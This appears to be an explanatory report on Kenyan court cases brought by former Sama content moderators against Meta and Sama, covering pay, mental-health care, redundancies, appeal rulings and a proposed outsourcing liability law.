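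OpenAI had given Perrigo a fuller answer in 2023, saying that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care on their project. Its "previous understanding" had been that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit material and let workers refuse tasks without a penalty. The wording suggests that OpenAI had relied on what it believed Sama was doing without checking with the workers. If so, it supports Wambalo's criticism better than Gebrekidan's, because OpenAI may not have known but could have found out. Meta had even less excuse for not knowing if, as Grace told Arends, its own software tracked workers' productivity and bathroom breaks.

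A client that wants to know may still struggle to get an honest answer through an outsourcing firm. A former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that a project manager would follow the client's visiting representative, even to the toilet, to stop workers from talking to him. Abdelkadir and colleagues propose that platforms' contracts with outsourcing firms require quarterly anonymous surveys of moderators' well-being, and that platforms use the results to enforce minimum standards. The surveys would give the client the knowledge Wambalo says it should have, but they would help workers only if the client acted on the results. Another TikTok moderator said he had raised concerns directly with the client's representatives, and that the next day "everything is the same".

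## What is the case against Sama and Meta, and where does it stand?

Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court lists "Naftali Andati Wambalo" as number 77 of the 183 petitioners in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a ruling in Petition E052 of 2023. A petition here is a claim that someone has violated constitutional rights. The list also includes Gebrekidan and Nkunzimana, who appeared with him on *60 Minutes*. This is almost certainly the case CBS meant when it reported in November 2024 that he was one of about 200 workers suing Sama and Meta.

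Wambalo was not among the 43 people who started the case. He joined on 13 April 2023, after the lawyers had drafted the petition. The petition describes the petitioners as Facebook content moderators, which supports the inference that he moderated posts as well as labelling images. It also says they were all working at the Nairobi premises at the time, which would place him at Sama in early 2023, but this may not be true of him because he joined later. The court rulings rely on sworn statements from Gebrekidan and two other moderators, Kiana Monique Arendse and Mahlet Yilma, and do not describe Wambalo's own experience.

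### Motaung's case and the redundancies

Daniel Motaung brought an earlier lawsuit against Meta and Sama in May 2022, on behalf of all current and former Facebook moderators at Sama. His lawyers accused the companies of forced labour and human trafficking in a statement circulated by the Kenyan technology-policy network KICTANet (2022). Sama replied that it had dismissed him lawfully and that he could not sue on behalf of people he had not named. In February 2023 the labour court found that he had not obtained the permission he needed to serve court papers on a foreign company, but it let him correct this and kept Meta in the case.

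By then Sama was closing its moderation business, which it had opened in March 2019. On 10 January 2023 managers told the moderators at a meeting that their jobs would end on 28 February. A second notice on 18 January moved the date to 31 March. The closure affected 260 people. The moderators say managers told them that Meta had refused to renew the contract. Sama denies this and says it had chosen to concentrate on computer vision, according to *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Employment and Labour Relations Court of Kenya, 2023).

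The petition, dated 17 March and filed on 20 March, alleges that the redundancy was a sham and that the companies wanted to get rid of the moderators because Motaung had sued. It also alleges that Meta gave the work to another outsourcing firm, Majorel, on condition that Majorel hire nobody who had moderated for Sama. The court temporarily blocked the dismissals the day the petition was filed, but Sama still left content moderation on 31 March.

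### What the workers want

The petitioners want their jobs back and a year's gross pay for unfair dismissal. Each also claims 50 million shillings in damages, about $385,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar. Of this, 10 million is for unfair labour practices, 20 million for violations of constitutional rights and 20 million for harm to mental health. The damages claimed for 183 people total about $70 million.

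They also say they should have earned 400,000 shillings a month, or about $18 an hour for a 40-hour week, and they want the difference paid from when they started. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that the moderators told the court they earned about $2.20 an hour, while colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. The salary claim therefore looks like a demand for equal pay with moderators abroad, and Wambalo's complaint on television follows the same reasoning.

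The petitioners want the companies to pay for lifelong treatment of any mental illness the work caused. They also ask for the same psychological support in Nairobi that Meta provides at its offices in California and Dublin. They want the court to cancel their non-disclosure agreements and to make the companies post notices saying that moderators may talk about their working conditions and form a union.

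### What the companies say

Meta's main defence is that it never employed the moderators. It says their written contracts were with Sama, and that it could neither extend them nor stop Sama from ending them. Meta also says Kenyan courts have no power over it because it is a foreign company that neither resides nor trades in Kenya. The workers' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, answers that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users and that Meta pays Kenya's digital service tax.

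Sama accepts that it was the moderators' employer and says its own managers supervised them. The moderators say Meta's software queued the posts they reviewed, timed their work and measured their performance. Sama also says the redundancies were genuine because it abolished every moderation job, and that it held four consultation meetings and paid more than the law required.

The dispute over the redundancies depends largely on who the employer was. Kenyan law allows redundancy when an employee's services have become superfluous. If Sama was the only employer, the jobs disappeared when Sama left the business. If Meta was also an employer, the work still existed and had moved to Majorel. Sama itself says Meta asked for the delay until 31 March so that the new provider could finish setting up, which gives the workers' case some support.

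The sworn statements also describe how Sama recruited and managed its moderators. Yilma says she answered a 2019 advertisement for Amharic-speaking call-centre agents while living in Ethiopia. Her offer letter called the job "Content Moderator", but she says she learned what that meant only during training, after she had moved to Nairobi. Unlike the similar complaint on *60 Minutes*, her statement names Sama. Sama replies that the letter stated the job, that trainees saw samples of the content and that they were free to leave. Leaving would have been harder for someone who had just moved to another country for the job.

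Yilma also says she had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day, spending no more than 60 seconds on each on average. Sama calls this impossible because 1,000 items would take over 16 hours, but it assumes that items took the full 60 seconds. Yilma says moderators had to watch only the first and last 15 seconds of a video. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 items would take a little over eight hours, so her upper figure is barely possible in a full shift without breaks. Sama denies disciplining anyone for slow work.

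The evidence on counselling helps explain why Wambalo and Sama disagree. Sama's exhibits show counsellors with accreditation or associate status from a Kenyan professional body. Gebrekidan complains that they were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists, the specialists Wambalo asked for. Sama also says it blurred and muted disturbing material, scheduled counselling every two weeks and provided insurance covering mental health, with an outpatient limit of 50,000 shillings (about $385).

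### The interim orders of June 2023

On 2 June 2023 Judge Ongaya granted most of what the workers wanted for the period before trial. The interim orders stopped the dismissals, extended expiring contracts and prohibited retaliation. They barred Meta from replacing the moderators through Majorel unless it also kept them in work. They required Meta and Sama to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care" instead of wellness counselling.

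Ongaya based the orders on a finding that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and Sama its agent. He reasoned that Meta owned the work, provided the software, set the rules and used its measurements to determine pay. He saw no valid reason for the redundancies because the work still existed.

Both sides agreed to mediation in August 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but Coda Story reported in October that the talks had failed and the case was returning to court. Majorel later told the appeal judges that the orders had kept it from moderating content and that it had made more than 200 of its own staff redundant in December 2023.

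### Two appeal judgments on one day

Three appeal judges decided the companies' appeals on 20 September 2024. They ruled that Meta had to remain in the case, as the workers wanted, but ruled against the workers on the interim orders.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's attempts to be removed from both Motaung's case and the one Wambalo had joined. Meta had raised its objections as points of law, without sworn evidence. The judges held that the objections depended on disputed facts that only a full hearing could settle, including whether Meta employed the moderators and whether its online business counts as business in Kenya.

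The ruling lets the claims against Meta go ahead, and in that sense news reports were right that Meta can be sued in Kenya. But the judges did not find that Meta does business in Kenya or employed anyone there, and Meta can still win on both points at trial.

Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled against the workers in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) and cancelled all of Ongaya's interim orders. Before granting a temporary injunction, a Kenyan court asks whether the applicants have a plausible case, whether they would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair and, if still in doubt, which side would suffer more. Orders that force a party to do something new, such as providing psychiatric care, need a stronger case. The appeal judges said Ongaya had gone far beyond these tests and in effect written a final judgment before hearing all the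 evidence.

This is a reasonable criticism of the procedure, since Ongaya had declared Meta the principal employer before a trial on that question. It does not mean he was wrong about Meta or about the moderators' need for care. The appeal judges expressly left the legality of the redundancies, the alleged illnesses and their causes for trial.

The judges also dismissed the application that the March 2023 orders depended on, so in practice the workers appear to have lost all their temporary protection. When Wambalo asked on television for psychiatrists two months later, no court order required the companies to provide them.

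### The medical evidence

The rulings describe only one psychiatric diagnosis. In October 2021 Pius Kigamwa, a consultant psychiatrist, found that a moderator had insomnia related to her changing hours of sleep, and recommended day shifts. Ongaya treated this as evidence that content moderation causes mental illness. But the diagnosis, as the ruling summarises it, concerns shift work, which is not specific to content moderation, and does not mention violent material.

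These rulings do not include the psychiatric evaluations of the wider group of moderators, so they do not show how many people were ill or with what. A sound diagnosis made after someone has left the job can show that the person is ill, but it does not settle what caused the illness. Nightmares about particular videos would be good evidence of a link to the work. But some of the moderators are refugees from war, and many lost their income and their right to stay in Kenya along with the job, which could also have contributed. Separating these causes would require medical histories from before they worked at Sama or a comparison with similar people who never moderated content.

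Sama denies that its work caused any illness. But Ongaya noted that Sama had offered departing moderators a year of further counselling, and took this as a sign that it knew the work was hazardous. The offer suggests that Sama saw a risk, but it does little to show whether the job made any particular person ill.

### The position in December 2026

More than three and a half years after Wambalo joined the case, there is no known settlement or final judgment. The latest reported step came in February 2026, when the labour court postponed a ruling, which delayed progress towards a trial, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ngugi reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

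In a separate claim, which Muthoni reported in August 2026, thirty former workers who lost their jobs in the April 2026 redundancies are suing Meta and Sama with a different lawyer. The headline calls them moderators, but much of the work they describe is data annotation, including labelling footage from Meta's camera glasses. Muthoni reports that they are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, but those figures would mean 36 people, not thirty. Muthoni uses code names for the two workers described, and nothing connects Wambalo with this claim.

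Meta also faces a Kenyan case about how Facebook posts affect the public. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, allege that Meta's algorithms spread hatred during the Tigray war. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026.

### The proposed liability law

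Parliament may make future claims against client companies harder. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 would make outsourcing firms liable for their workers' claims, as TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* explains. Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot introduced the bill about two months after the appeal judgments. In a post that Kenyans.co.ke quoted, he said industry had asked for changes to make Kenya more attractive to investors.

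In December 2024, President Ruto told Sama's representatives that the law had changed and nobody could take them to court any more, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). Both claims were wrong, because the bill had not become law and its text puts responsibility on firms such as Sama. Workers object to the bill because it would mainly benefit clients such as Meta. Tech workers challenged it in the High Court in 2025, arguing that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally, according to *Kenya* (Nderi, 2025).

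Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, presents the bill as a gain for workers. He says it would extend the legal definition of an employee to people who work remotely for outsourcing firms, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). That could help workers whose firms deny employing them. It would do little for Sama's moderators, who had employment contracts and whose difficulty is holding Meta legally responsible.

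Otieno and colleagues report that Parliament approved the changes in August 2026, but do not say whether they have taken effect. It is also unclear whether they would apply to work done before 2023. The petition also relies on constitutional rights, and in April 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court held that someone who controls workers can violate those rights without having a contract with them. If that reasoning survives a trial, part of the case against Meta could continue even under the new law. Mutemi told the Nation newspaper that a win could establish that technology companies are liable for wrongs against outsourced workers.

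### The workers' organisations

Moderators in Kenya formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, during the dispute over the Sama redundancies. The Data Labelers Association, which represents annotators, followed in 2025. Wambalo has done both kinds of work, but no available source names him as a founder, officer or member of either organisation.
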